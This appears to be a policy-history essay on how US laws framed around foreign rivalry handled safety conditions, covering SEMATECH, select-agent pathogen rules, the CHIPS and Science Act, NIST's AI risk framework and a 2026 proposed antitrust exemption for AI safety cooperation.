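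The occasional claim that campaigners won a share of SEMATECH's federal money for cleaner manufacturing is hard to confirm. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Contributions of DOE Weapons Labs and NIST to Semiconductor Technology* (1993) records that Congress renewed SEMATECH's funding for fiscal 1993 at the same $100 million as before. That year's defense appropriations act, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 102-396* (1992), reserves research money for dozens of specific projects, including $25 million to explore electric vehicles, but its research paragraphs set nothing aside for less toxic chipmaking. An earmark could have been elsewhere in the act, in the separate authorization act or in a nonbinding committee report. Without its text, we cannot tell how large or how binding it was, so the episode is weak evidence that campaigners can attach safety money to a law driven by a rival.

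Some environmental research did follow. Late in 1992 the chip industry's trade association assembled 15-year technology plans on 11 subjects, including environmental safety and health. In 1995 RTI, a research institute, and the Environmental Protection Agency organized a workshop on preventing pollution, which a group of suppliers linked to SEMATECH co-sponsored. The next year SEMATECH gave $750,000 to start a research center for cleaner chipmaking, according to SSTI, an organization that follows research policy. That was less than 1 percent of SEMATECH's federal grant for fiscal 1993. The National Science Foundation and an industry research body each promised the center $1 million a year for five years.

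Much of this work addressed problems that also cost companies money. The center's concerns included chip plants' heavy use of purified water and energy, although it was also looking for safer solvents. Projects at a later SEMATECH subsidiary cut plants' use of utilities by 10 to 20 percent, Silicon Semiconductor reported. By 1996 most manufacturers had voluntarily stopped using ethylene-based glycol ethers, a group of hazardous solvents, according to NSF (1996). None of these sources shows that the 1992 campaign was the cause.

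The historian Adam Quinn is more negative, concluding in Time in 2024 that activists' calls to redirect research money toward safety, and to use only adequately tested chemicals, "went for naught". He also describes how the same movement had helped win much lower legal limits on the solvent TCE in California, and a federal workplace standard that gave workers more information about chemicals. Those were ordinary health rules, not part of an effort to compete with a foreign rival, and they bound companies, which SEMATECH's research did not. Wilson was still asking for money for safer technologies, this time under the CHIPS and Science Act, in a statement released by the Sierra Club (2023).

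The companies' influence over the research could explain the result without any fear of Japan. Congress's audit agency, GAO, reported in 1992 that the member companies paid at least half of the research budget and argued that they were best placed to set its priorities. Companies that set their own research agenda will tend to favor productivity over costly precautions, whoever the competitor is. The secrecy prediction has somewhat more support. The U.S. Code shows that the original law exempted from the Freedom of Information Act any information that the government obtained from SEMATECH in confidence. If the Pentagon had received a list of hazardous substances in confidence, the campaign could not have used that act to get it.

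### Dangerous pathogens: theft and accidents

In 1995 a microbiologist obtained three vials of plague bacteria by misrepresenting the reasons for the purchase. Congress addressed the problem in section 511 of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, a law that the CDC, the federal public health agency, links to the Oklahoma City bombing. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, which administers the rules, the section required the health department to list dangerous "select agents", register the organizations that transferred them, and set safety requirements for those organizations. A laboratory that already held a listed agent and never shipped it did not have to register.

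Letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001. The USA PATRIOT Act, passed that October, barred some categories of people from handling select agents. A second law followed in June 2002, and Brickley's *New Antiterrorism Tenets Trouble Scientists* describes Congress as having acted quickly. The 2002 law extended the rules to anyone who possessed a select agent. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *History of FSAP* (2023), it also required security measures in addition to biosafety measures. Congress therefore kept the safety requirements and applied them to more laboratories.

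It also kept the program under the health and agriculture departments rather than moving it to defense. But an amendment later in 2002, noted in the U.S. Code, required the health secretary to set the security requirements "in collaboration with" the new Secretary of Homeland Security. The earlier text had required only consultation with the Attorney General. The June law also restricted public access to registration records and parts of inspection reports, and Congress backdated that subsection to 1996.

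The design seems to have put preventing theft ahead of preventing accidents. *New Select Agent Documents*, an official summary of the laws, describes the list as one of agents that could serve as weapons of terror or cause mass casualties. Such a list can omit agents that are dangerous in a laboratory. The SARS virus escaped from several laboratories in Asia in 2003 and 2004, but US regulators did not add it to the list until 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* (2009) also discusses the select agent program under biosecurity (preventing theft and misuse) rather than biosafety (preventing accidents).

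Later reviews found safety problems. In 2014, a CDC laboratory may have exposed dozens of the agency's staff to live anthrax. In October 2017, The Scientist reported that a yearlong GAO investigation had found flaws in approved laboratories' biosafety measures and a lack of independent oversight. Part of the difficulty resembles the AEC's, because the Department of Agriculture helps run the program and also has registered laboratories of its own, which GAO maps in its report.

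But these lapses don't show that security rules made laboratories less safe. To establish that, we would need accident rates from before 1996 or from similar laboratories outside the program, and nobody kept a reliable count. Registered laboratories may well be safer than they would have been without the program. There is good evidence that Congress designed the rules mainly to prevent theft, but only weak evidence that this emphasis caused accidents.

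### Shared patterns, and the difference that ownership makes

The prediction about secrecy fits these laws best of the four, since all three restricted what the public could learn. Some of these restrictions were reasonable, because a public map of anthrax stocks would help a thief. The prediction about defense agencies fits poorly. Civilians took over atomic energy from the Army, and civilian departments kept responsibility for the pathogen rules. The Pentagon did fund SEMATECH, but Congress was not taking an existing safety task away from a civilian agency.

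In each case, the people responsible for safety had another job that mattered more to them, whether that was building reactors, improving chip production or running laboratories. Securitization theory doesn't predict this pattern, which could occur under any law, with or without a foreign rival. For AI, the choice of agency may therefore matter as much as the wording of the duty. A civilian agency told to promote American AI could handle a testing requirement as badly as the Pentagon would.

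The earlier cases differ from AI most in ownership. In 1946 the government owned the fissionable material and the plants that made it, so Congress could impose secrecy and civilian control without overcoming an established industry. Private companies develop today's frontier models, and they can lobby against a duty before it becomes law. The better nuclear comparison is therefore the period after 1954, when private owners needed a license to run a reactor. Licensing gave the AEC a power that CAISI lacks, although the Detroit case shows that an agency may choose not to use it.

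SEMATECH's members owned their technology too, and the government's influence came from paying half of the consortium's costs. Conditions attached to funding bind only the companies that want it, and the same is true of a safety clause in a Pentagon AI contract.

The pathogen rules are the closest match to AI in ownership, because they apply to universities and companies as well as government laboratories. They show that Congress can impose duties on private holders of a dangerous technology, and can do so quickly after an attack. The number of organizations to oversee was also manageable, with 230 registered in 2024 according to the Federal Select Agent Program, and there are fewer frontier AI developers than that. But most laboratories that study dangerous pathogens aren't competing to sell them, so the rules probably met less commercial resistance than a testing duty for AI would. It is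 also easier to list a bacterium by name than to define which AI models are dangerous, particularly when developers release new ones every few months.

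## What happened to the conditions in the CHIPS and Science Act?

The CHIPS and Science Act became law on August 9, 2022, after three years in which its sponsors increasingly cited competition with China. It gave chipmakers tens of billions of dollars and attached conditions on where they could expand, how they paid construction workers and what they did for local communities. Few of these conditions are AI safety provisions. But unlike most AI clauses, they have been in force long enough to show what happens to a condition after Congress passes it.

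### From a research bill to a chip bill

The American Institute of Physics (AIP) traces the law to a 2019 conversation in the Senate gym between Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. Members of both parties were worried about China's growing technological strength. Later that year Schumer proposed giving the National Science Foundation (NSF) $100 billion over five years for technologies such as AI. The two senators revived the plan in 2021 as the Endless Frontier Act. Schumer then put it into a larger package on competition with China, along with money for chip factories, hoping it would pass with votes from both parties. The fiscal 2021 NDAA had authorized chip subsidies but hadn't funded them, so the factories still needed the money, as the Congressional Research Service's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) explains.

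The Senate passed the package as the US Innovation and Competition Act, which had grown to 2,376 pages (Ambrose, 2021, *Halftime for R&D Push as Senate Passes Endless Frontier Bill*). Nineteen Republicans voted for it. The House passed its own version, the America COMPETES Act, and negotiations over the two stalled in July 2022. Senate leaders considered passing the chip money alone after chipmakers warned that they might build abroad. Roll Call reported that a handful of senators refused to support a chips-only bill, including Roger Wicker of Mississippi, who called the research provisions essential if the country hoped to "outcompete China".

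| Version | Vote | New NSF technology directorate, over five years | Chip programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schumer and Young's original plan | None | $100 billion | None |
| Senate bill, June 2021 | 68–32 | $29 billion | $52 billion |
| House bill, February 2022 | 222–210 | Close to the final figure | $52 billion |
| Final law, July 2022 | Senate 64–33, House 243–187 | About $16 billion | $52 billion |

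The research figures in *Compromise Version of COMPETES Act Set for Final Votes* (Ambrose, 2022) were only targets, which later Congresses could meet or ignore. Congress appropriated the chip money, and the amount barely changed between versions. So the argument about competing with China seems to have been enough to get the factories funded, while the research plan that started the effort shrank by more than four-fifths.

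Senators could also cite competition with China to argue for removing conditions. In the Senate debate of June 8, 2021 (*Endless Frontier Act*, Congressional Record, 2021), John Cornyn of Texas tried to delete a requirement that subsidized projects pay construction workers the prevailing local wage. He warned that the requirement would weaken support for the bill, which the country could not risk while competing with China. Rick Scott of Florida acknowledged an urgent threat from China but objected to the bill's cost. Maria Cantwell, who managed the bill, compared it to the Manhattan Project and wished for "a Leslie Groves of today".

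Some clauses failed for reasons unrelated to China. Cantwell asked the Senate to accept 42 amendments together, including one to make NSF's grants more transparent. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected because of the national debt, and his objection blocked all 42. A count of the bill's failed transparency clauses would still include that one.

### Four groups of conditions

The limits on chipmakers' business in China became stricter before enactment. The 2021 defense law already let the government recover a grant if a company knowingly did certain joint research with a "foreign entity of concern", according to White & Case's *President Biden Signs CHIPS and Science Act into Law*. Under U.S. Congress' *Public Law 117–167* (2022), a company that takes a grant must also agree not to significantly expand chip manufacturing in China or other countries of concern for ten years. If it breaks the agreement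 and does not correct the violation within 45 days, the Commerce secretary must recover the entire grant.

Exceptions allow a company to keep running its existing plants for older chips and to build new ones that mainly serve the local market. The secretary can also waive repayment if the company takes steps that reduce the risk to national security.

Congress also exempted the secretary's decisions under this clause from most of the ordinary rules on public comment and court review, and made the companies' records confidential. The secretary must still invite comment before adding to the list of older chips. These exemptions could count as an exceptional measure. The confidentiality rule is some evidence that clauses aimed at a rival lead to more secrecy, although agencies often keep business records confidential in ordinary programs too.

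Provisions on research security, meaning protection of American research from foreign governments, had a more mixed result, even though they were aimed at the rival. The final law bars researchers with federal grants from joining "malign" foreign talent programs, and requires universities with NSF funding to disclose large sums from countries of concern. But negotiators left out a tougher bill by Rob Portman of Ohio, which the Senate had included in 2021. It would have let the State Department refuse more visas and made it a crime to conceal foreign funding on a grant application. The House bill had nothing similar. The Senate had also voted 55 to 40 to set aside an amendment from Marco Rubio to keep grants away from companies with financial ties to China, according to Wikipedia's *United States Innovation and Competition Act*.

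The labor conditions did better in Congress than their opponents expected. Cornyn's amendment failed 42 to 58, with eight Republicans voting against it, and the final law kept the prevailing-wage rule. Applicants also had to show that they had committed to "worker and community investment", including training and programs for economically disadvantaged people. The law bars recipients from spending grants on dividends or share buybacks. Negotiators cut other labor provisions in the final talks. Lewis-Burke, a lobbying firm that represents universities, lists labor among the subjects they cut, but also lists trade and foreign relations, which included many of the measures against China.

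Only the final group contains AI safety provisions as defined here. Section 10232 directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to support technical standards for "safe and trustworthy" AI and to create a framework for managing AI's risks, which NIST published in 2023. It also allows, but does not require, NIST to set up testbeds to study how AI systems fail or come under attack. Another section requires NIST to run a program to test facial recognition and other biometric systems for accuracy and bias, and to publish the findings for a general audience.

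Lewis-Burke found that the final law kept the vast majority of the science provisions in both bills, so these clauses probably met little resistance. They also required very little of companies, since the AI standards are voluntary and so is product testing for biometrics vendors. The duty to publish test results is a small counterexample to the prediction that China bills replace publication with confidential briefings, but it would be a stronger one if vendors had to take part.

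### Which promises Congress paid for

The law authorized large funding increases for NSF, NIST and the Energy Department's Office of Science. For fiscal 2023 it set a combined ceiling of $22.4 billion, but Congress provided $19.6 billion, a shortfall of 12 percent according to *CHIPS and Science Funding Update*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The ceiling rose to $26.8 billion for fiscal 2024 and $28.8 billion for fiscal 2025. FAS's *CHIPS and Science Funding Gaps Continues to Stifle Scientific Competitiveness* put the gap at over $8 billion by then.

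NSF's funding is far below what the law planned. The law's target for fiscal 2027 was $18.9 billion, about twice what the agency had been getting. *Congress Funded Science — But Agencies Aren't Spending the Money* (Griffin, 2026) reports that Congress gave NSF $8.75 billion for fiscal 2026, which is less than half the target for the following year. Congress had rejected much deeper cuts proposed by President Trump. NSF has also been slow to award the money to researchers. By mid-April 2026 it had awarded 613 grants in the fiscal year, about a fifth of the usual number by that date, according to *NSF lags in grant awards and Trump again proposes deep cuts* (APS News, 2026).

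The law funded NIST's chip programs directly but left its other work, including the AI standards, dependent on yearly appropriations. It appropriated $39 billion for factory subsidies and $11 billion for chip research, nearly all of it through the Commerce Department, to which NIST belongs. It also set a target of $2.3 billion a year for NIST, roughly double the agency's earlier budget. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the chip programs had received their full appropriations, but that the agency was still trying to secure funding for other work Congress had authorized. A clause on safe AI can therefore stay in law while the agency responsible for it lacks the staff Congress intended it to have.

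Congress also missed the research targets it set in 2007 and 2010, as Ambrose points out, so shortfalls of this kind are normal and this one should not be blamed on the rival threat. Supporters of research also kept using the China argument. An NSF spokesman, for example, contrasted the fiscal 2024 cut with the rapid investments of competitors "such as China". The argument seems to work better for a single large appropriation than for budgets that Congress must renew every year. Science groups seem to have anticipated this problem, since they asked for a guaranteed $10 billion in the 2022 law, but they did not get it.

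### Chip plants and environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. It applied to many chip plants because the government was helping to pay for them. This was a general duty, not a condition that Congress had added in the 2022 law.

In 2023 Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, proposed exempting some chip plants from environmental reviews. The Senate passed their bill unanimously and the House passed it by 257 to 125, Data Center Dynamics reported. Biden signed the bill, the *Building Chips in America Act of 2023* (U.S. Congress, 2024), on October 2, 2024. One criterion for exemption is that construction begin by the end of 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. enacts law to exempt select fabs from environmental reviews*. The law also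 lets the Commerce Department reuse earlier studies for projects that still need a review.

Supporters of the exemption argued that the plants already had to meet federal, state and local environmental rules, and that another review could take years. TelecomLead's *US signs law exempting some U.S. semiconductor projects from environmental reviews* reports that the Sierra Club and other environmental groups regarded the reviews as essential safeguards. House Democratic leaders also objected, according to Casper (2024). The supporters' argument about timing was reasonable, since some companies had started building before a review could have influenced the design. But a review can also reveal problems that existing permits do not cover, such as the use of hazardous solvents, and exempt projects no longer undergo that check.

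### What Intel's new contract left out

In an August 2022 order, reprinted in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, Biden told agencies carrying out the law to give priority to union jobs and to opportunities for small, minority-owned, veteran-owned and women-owned businesses. In February 2023, the Commerce Department asked companies seeking more than $150 million to submit a plan for giving their workers access to child care. Congress had required commitments to workers in general terms, but the department added the child care requirement itself, so a later administration could remove it without asking Congress.

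The conditions on Intel's grants changed in August 2025, when the Trump administration agreed to release $5.7 billion in grants that Intel had not yet received and to pay $3.2 billion under a separate military chip program. In exchange, the government would receive up to 433 million Intel shares, about a tenth of the company. Under the terms in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the government must vote with Intel's board on most questions, so the shares give it little power to insist on anything the old contract had required.

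Five days later the two sides amended that contract. The text that Intel filed deletes four annexes in full:

- program requirements
- prevailing wages
- reporting
- direct funding for workforce activities

It also removes construction milestones and the government's share of unexpectedly high profits. Intel may now use a $65 million award meant for workforce programs to fund its factories. The annex on China and the ban on using grants for dividends or buybacks remain in force.

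Under the amendment, failing to carry out the worker commitments that Congress wrote into the statute still counts as a default, but only during the "period of performance". That period now ends once Intel has paid eligible costs equal to its maximum award. The awards in the contract add up to $7.865 billion, and Intel certified that it had already spent at least that much. On a plain reading, the period ended almost as soon as the amendment took effect, which leaves the government with little or nothing to enforce from then on.

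The amendment sets no such time limit on the China annex, but it does set one on a separate clause about dealings with foreign entities of concern, so even in this contract not every term aimed at the rival was left unchanged. Intel must still obey the statute's prevailing-wage rule, which the amendment did not repeal, but the contract no longer sets out how Intel should show that it has complied.

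### The program in 2026

The Commerce Department is still making awards, and it now regularly requires an ownership stake in return. Young, who had helped start the effort in 2019, objected after the Intel deal that the law was never meant to give the government large stakes in companies. In July 2026 the department signed letters of intent to give seven companies a combined $874 million in exchange for minority stakes (Nazzaro, 2026, *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies*). In September it completed $775 million in awards to five quantum computing companies, again in exchange for shares (Hsiao, 2026, *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached*). The most recent award, announced on November 24, gives Diraq up to $38 million (NIST, 2026, *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq*).

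The purpose has also shifted from subsidizing chip factories to supporting a wider range of computing for AI, according to *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence* (Cytera, 2026). Section 10232 is still in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, and its wording hasn't changed since 2022.

### Did the terms aimed at China last longer?

| Term | Whom it protects | In the 2022 law | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
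| Limit on expansion in China | The nation | Mandatory, with full repayment | Kept, including in Intel's contract |
| Portman's visa and disclosure rules | The nation | Dropped | Not applicable |
| Prevailing wages | Workers | Mandatory | In law, but Intel's contract annex deleted |
| Worker and community commitments | Workers | Required to qualify for a grant | In law, but apparently no longer enforceable under Intel's contract |
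| Environmental review | The public | Applied under the 1969 act | Many plants exempt |
| Research budgets | Researchers | Authorized, not appropriated | Far below target |
| Standards for safe AI | The public | NIST must support them; companies may ignore them | In law, unchanged |

The claim that terms aimed at the rival survived while the others were lost fits the years after 2022 fairly well, but it fits the drafting stage much less well. Congress protected construction workers' wages in a direct vote and dropped Portman's proposals from the same law. Most of the losses came later, when far fewer people were paying attention, through a separate statute, yearly budgets and a renegotiated contract.

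The government may have removed these terms because they slowed construction. That explains the environmental exemption well, and perhaps the loss of Intel's milestones, since the deal was meant to release money quickly. It is less convincing for the reporting annex, because writing reports to the Commerce Department would hardly have delayed a factory.

Another explanation is that the worker conditions lacked bipartisan support. Cornyn called the prevailing-wage rule a partisan labor policy (Congressional Record 2021), and most Republicans voted with him. The Biden administration then added conditions of its own, which became an obvious target when Republicans took office. But partisanship can't explain the environmental exemption, which no senator opposed and a Democratic president signed.

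The difference between statute and contract probably explains more than either. The Intel amendment removed workforce requirements "except as required by law". Congress had written the China limit into law in detail, with a fixed period and a mandatory penalty, but it had asked companies only to make commitments to workers and left most of the specifics to the department. Even an administration with no interest in China would have found the China limit harder to remove than the workforce requirements.

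That explanation leaves open why Congress gave the China limit a stronger penalty in 2022. Members may have feared China more than they cared about training programs, as securitization theory would predict. Or a forbidden factory may be easier to define than an adequate commitment to a community. Comparing Intel's contract with those of other grant recipients would help explain Intel's deletions. If companies that did not give the government shares kept their worker annexes, the bargain over shares would explain the deletions better than the rivalry with China.

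## Which civilian AI safety measures became law through defense bills?

In the fiscal 2021 NDAA, Congress told NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, to write a framework for managing AI's risks. That framework is the clearest example of a civilian AI safety measure becoming law through a defense bill. The CHIPS and Science Act later repeated the assignment.

Legislators used the NDAA for broad policy long before they used it for AI. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Nunn-Lugar program, which paid to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons, began as a proposed NDAA amendment. On AI, legislators first asked for advice.

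### A commission that could only advise

The fiscal 2019 NDAA created the National Security Commission on AI, a temporary advisory body of 15 members chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Congress asked the commission how the United States could advance AI for national security, and told it to consider subjects including ethics and the risks of military use, but gave it no power to make rules. The same law effectively banned the government from using equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE.

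The commission's final report, published in March 2021, mentions China 696 times and has a chapter on "justified confidence", meaning good evidence that an AI system will work as intended. The commission advised the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to expand their testing, and advised NIST to provide and regularly update standards, measurements and tools for judging AI models. Commissioners who worried a great deal about China also wanted more testing, partly because officers won't rely on a system they don't trust. But this testing mainly protects the organization that uses a system, and does much less for members of the public affected by a model someone else bought.

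Congress ordered NIST's framework two months before the commission's final report came out, so the commission can't take full credit for it. The commission's interim recommendations in 2019 and 2020 may have helped.

### How the risk framework became law

The leaders of the House Science Committee introduced the National AI Initiative Act as a separate bill in March 2020. Congress then made it a division of the fiscal 2021 NDAA. President Trump vetoed the defense bill for reasons unrelated to AI, including that it did not repeal a legal protection for social media companies, and Congress overrode the veto on January 1, 2021. The law firm Wiley, in *Federal AI Efforts Will Be Greatly Boosted by 2021 NDAA*, called the result "a massive step forward" for AI policy well beyond defense.

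The responsible committee's own leaders had written the text, so its consent was not an obstacle, as it often is for riders.

According to the text in the legal database Lexaris, NIST's director "shall work to develop, and periodically update" a "voluntary risk management framework", with a deadline of two years after enactment. This requires the director only to work on the framework, and no company has to adopt it. The framework appears to have been voluntary in the 2020 bill too, so it counts as kept rather than weakened.

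Under the act, as codified in the U.S. Code, NIST must also support standards for trustworthy AI and for testing whether training data and applications are biased. The act lists continued American leadership in AI research among its purposes but does not name China there. It therefore put less emphasis on the threat from a rival than later bills did.

| Feature | The NIST framework |
|---|---|
| Mandatory? | For NIST, yes; for companies, no |
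| Who is covered? | Only NIST has a duty; any organization may use the framework |
| Which agency acts? | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Who sees the results? | The public |
| Is there money? | Authorized, but dependent on yearly appropriations |
| Does it expire? | The duty doesn't; the authorized sums end with fiscal 2025 |

The sums cover all of NIST's work under this part of the act. They rise from $77.4 million for fiscal 2023 to $93.7 million for fiscal 2025, according to the U.S. Code's *Standards for artificial intelligence* (2021).

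The framework's strengths are that it is published and that the act assigned it to a civilian agency, NIST. Its weakness is coverage, because developers can legally ignore it and the act gives NIST no way to find out which ones do.

### The framework since 2023

NIST released the framework on January 26, 2023, 25 days after the deadline. It describes how an organization can govern, map, measure and manage the risks of its AI systems. beSpacific's *NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* quotes NIST describing it as "rights-preserving". Federal News Network noted at the time that it was non-binding and not specific to any industry. Companies had little reason to object because they could decline to follow it, and a policy director at the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, praised its "holistic" approach, according to SC Magazine's *NIST risk management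 framework for AI issued*.

The framework stayed in place after the presidency changed because Congress had required it by statute. President Biden's October 2023 order gave NIST further work, including guidelines for generative AI and help in making testing environments available. NIST lists that order as rescinded on January 20, 2025, the day Trump returned to office.

A president can still change the wording of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework far more easily than its legal basis. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan, a policy document rather than an executive order, called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. Congress had made such a revision easy by telling NIST to update the framework periodically and leaving most of its contents to the agency. But the plan could not cancel NIST's separate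 legal duty to support standards for bias testing, which was still in the U.S. Code in 2026, after the fiscal 2026 NDAA had passed.

### A binding bill and an intelligence center

In December 2024, Mitt Romney and four other senators proposed a far stronger measure, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models before release for a few catastrophic dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and help with cyberattacks.

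A short list of the worst harms probably makes a binding rule easier to defend, since few people would object to preventing novices from getting help with a nerve agent. But the list leaves out discrimination, invasions of privacy and unreliable systems, all of which NIST's voluntary framework addresses.

The bill never received a vote, despite its title. Its failure is weak evidence about whether the China argument works, because the sponsors introduced it on December 19, after they had missed what Kingdon calls the policy window. The Senate had cleared the fiscal 2025 NDAA a day earlier, and two weeks later the Congress ended and Romney retired from the Senate.

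The fiscal 2025 NDAA included an AI Security Center at the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency. The provision came from the intelligence authorization bill, the yearly policy law for the spy agencies, which Congress often attaches to the NDAA. The NSA had already opened such a center in 2023, so Congress was mostly giving an existing office a basis in law. The center helps protect AI systems, especially those used for national security, from attack, so this is at best a partial safety provision. No civilian agency lost the task, so it also isn't an example of a duty moving to defense.

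Negotiators left the National AI Research Resource, which would have given academic researchers access to computing power and data, out of the fiscal 2025 NDAA, according to Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024). The resource wasn't a safety provision, although safety researchers could have used it. The fiscal 2021 NDAA had created a task force to study the idea, and the task force estimated that the resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years.

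The Senate's procedure that year gave sponsors few chances to object. Axios' *The tech provisions in the Senate NDAA amendment package* (2024) reported that senators did not plan to debate their version of the defense bill on the floor. They relied on a prepared package of amendments instead.

### An antitrust exemption for safety cooperation

The most ambitious attempt came in 2026, when several members of Congress tried to use the fiscal 2027 NDAA to let competing AI companies cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

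Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* makes the case for an antitrust exemption. If one company's researchers find a dangerous weakness that other models may share, its lawyers may hesitate to let them call a competitor. An agreement to delay a release is legally riskier, because courts can treat an agreement to limit output as illegal without weighing its benefits. Even when courts do weigh the benefits, public safety arguments tend to fare badly. A company that delays alone may lose customers, so each has a reason to release.

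There is some direct evidence that these antitrust fears matter. Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. He testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) by Chinese companies, and had not discussed how to counter it. But antitrust law is also a convenient excuse for companies that would prefer not to help their competitors. Just Security's contributors acknowledge that rivalry may limit cooperation too, and disclose that their own institute drafted an earlier proposal and advised the sponsors.

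The exemption protects two activities. Companies could share information or assistance about a listed AI risk, and they could coordinate to delay or limit a model's development or release if they notified the government first. The six listed risks are:

- theft or hostile use of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea
- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
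- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers
- vulnerability to unauthorized access

A company that claimed the exemption in court would have to prove that it acted in good faith and almost entirely for safety. The information-sharing clause does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts.

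The text went through three public versions in five weeks. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, offered the first to the House as *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, filed a Senate amendment that the Congressional Record printed on July 13. Ten days later they introduced a separate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026).

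| | House amendment, June 18 | Senate amendment, July 13 | Separate Senate bill, July 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading | "Frontier model risks" | "Adversarial threats and AI security risks" | "Adversarial Threats and Security Risks" |
| Place of foreign theft in the list of risks | Fifth | Fifth | First |
| Protection for delays | Sharing information to coordinate a delay | Same | Coordinating and making agreements |
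| Who receives notice of a delay | Attorney General and Federal Trade Commission | Attorney General | Head of the Justice Department's antitrust division |
| Can the public see the notice? | No | No | No |

All three versions take their definition of AI from the fiscal 2019 NDAA, the law that set up the commission.

This is close to a comparison of the same text under two framings, which would be the best test of framing's effect. Between June and July the sponsors changed the heading and moved foreign theft to the top, but they kept the clause on losing control of AI and strengthened the protection for delays. One safety clause became slightly narrower, since self-improving AI had to create a "substantial" risk in the final version rather than a "reasonable" one. The text doesn't seem to have lost much of its safety content under the stronger framing.

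The new framing can't explain the secrecy either, because the June version already kept the notices from the public. Its drafters more likely borrowed the secrecy from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gave companies similar protection when they exchange information about hacking. The effect could still be serious, because the leading AI companies could agree to limit a new model and would have to tell only one official.

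The comparison is far from perfect, because the versions went to different chambers and even the June text was an amendment to a defense bill. The clause also gives companies a new freedom, and one that imposed a duty on them might have fared worse.

### How the China argument brought allies and then ran out

The sponsors presented the separate bill as a defense against Chinese espionage. The press release *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) lists loss of control last among the bill's four purposes and does not mention that companies could agree to delay a model. It quotes supporters from Google, the Heritage Foundation and the American Enterprise Institute, as well as from Encode AI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaign for AI safety. Few binding safety bills could attract that combination of supporters.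 The House version had nine cosponsors, five Republicans and four Democrats, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026).

For a time, the AI antitrust exemption seemed likely to pass with the NDAA. Senators had secured a narrow version in the bill earlier in the year, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. The dispute over the Iran war then stalled the bill.

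By September the debate had moved from espionage to slowing AI down. AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so they could coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. On September 15, Josh Hawley of Missouri said he would never consent to an exemption, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, accused AI executives of trying to lock in a monopoly. Cruz also said companies that believed they were about to destroy the world should simply stop. *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (Mark, 2026) reproduced both senators' remarks from Politico. A single company can legally stop today, but an agreement among companies to stop together may be illegal.

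The senators' text was narrower than what the companies reportedly wanted because it required notice, a listed risk and proof of good faith. But it covered coordinated delays in training and release, so it overlapped with what the critics were attacking.

Opposition also came from outside the Republican leadership. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the companies' request a ruse and proposed another way to structure safety talks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts about agreements to slow the release of new capabilities. Most opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance from the enforcement agencies. One cited *National Society of Professional Engineers*, a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected the claim that price competition would endanger public safety. Another warned that industries have long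 used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards.

Guidance would be quicker to issue and easier to correct. But according to Just Security, a federal agency's promise not to sue would not prevent private lawsuits or claims under state law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued guidance on sharing cyber threats in 2014, and Congress still thought it necessary to pass the 2015 act. Guidance would probably remove much of the hesitation about modest exchanges of information, but cautious lawyers seem unlikely to rely on it for an agreement to delay a model.

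The exemption had not become law by December 4.

### Why some measures survived

None of the measures that became law imposed a duty on AI developers. The commission gave advice, NIST wrote a voluntary framework, and the NSA center worked on security. Romney's bill, which would have bound developers, did not pass. This pattern fits the industry lobbying explanation fairly well.

Being voluntary was not enough to secure a measure's place in a defense bill. The 2015 cybersecurity act is voluntary, costs the government little and has a strong security rationale, yet negotiators left its renewal out of the fiscal 2026 NDAA, MeriTalk reported. Rand Paul, who chaired the Senate committee responsible for the act, had opposed a simple renewal. The antitrust exemption is also optional for companies, and it too met opposition from senators on the committee that oversees its subject, the Judiciary Committee.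 Consent from the responsible committee therefore looks about as important as voluntary form, and the NIST framework had both.

Technology companies also failed to get a block on state AI laws into the fiscal 2026 NDAA. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reports that House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the bill "wasn't the best place" for it. Companies seem to find it easier to keep new requirements out of a defense bill than to add provisions they want.

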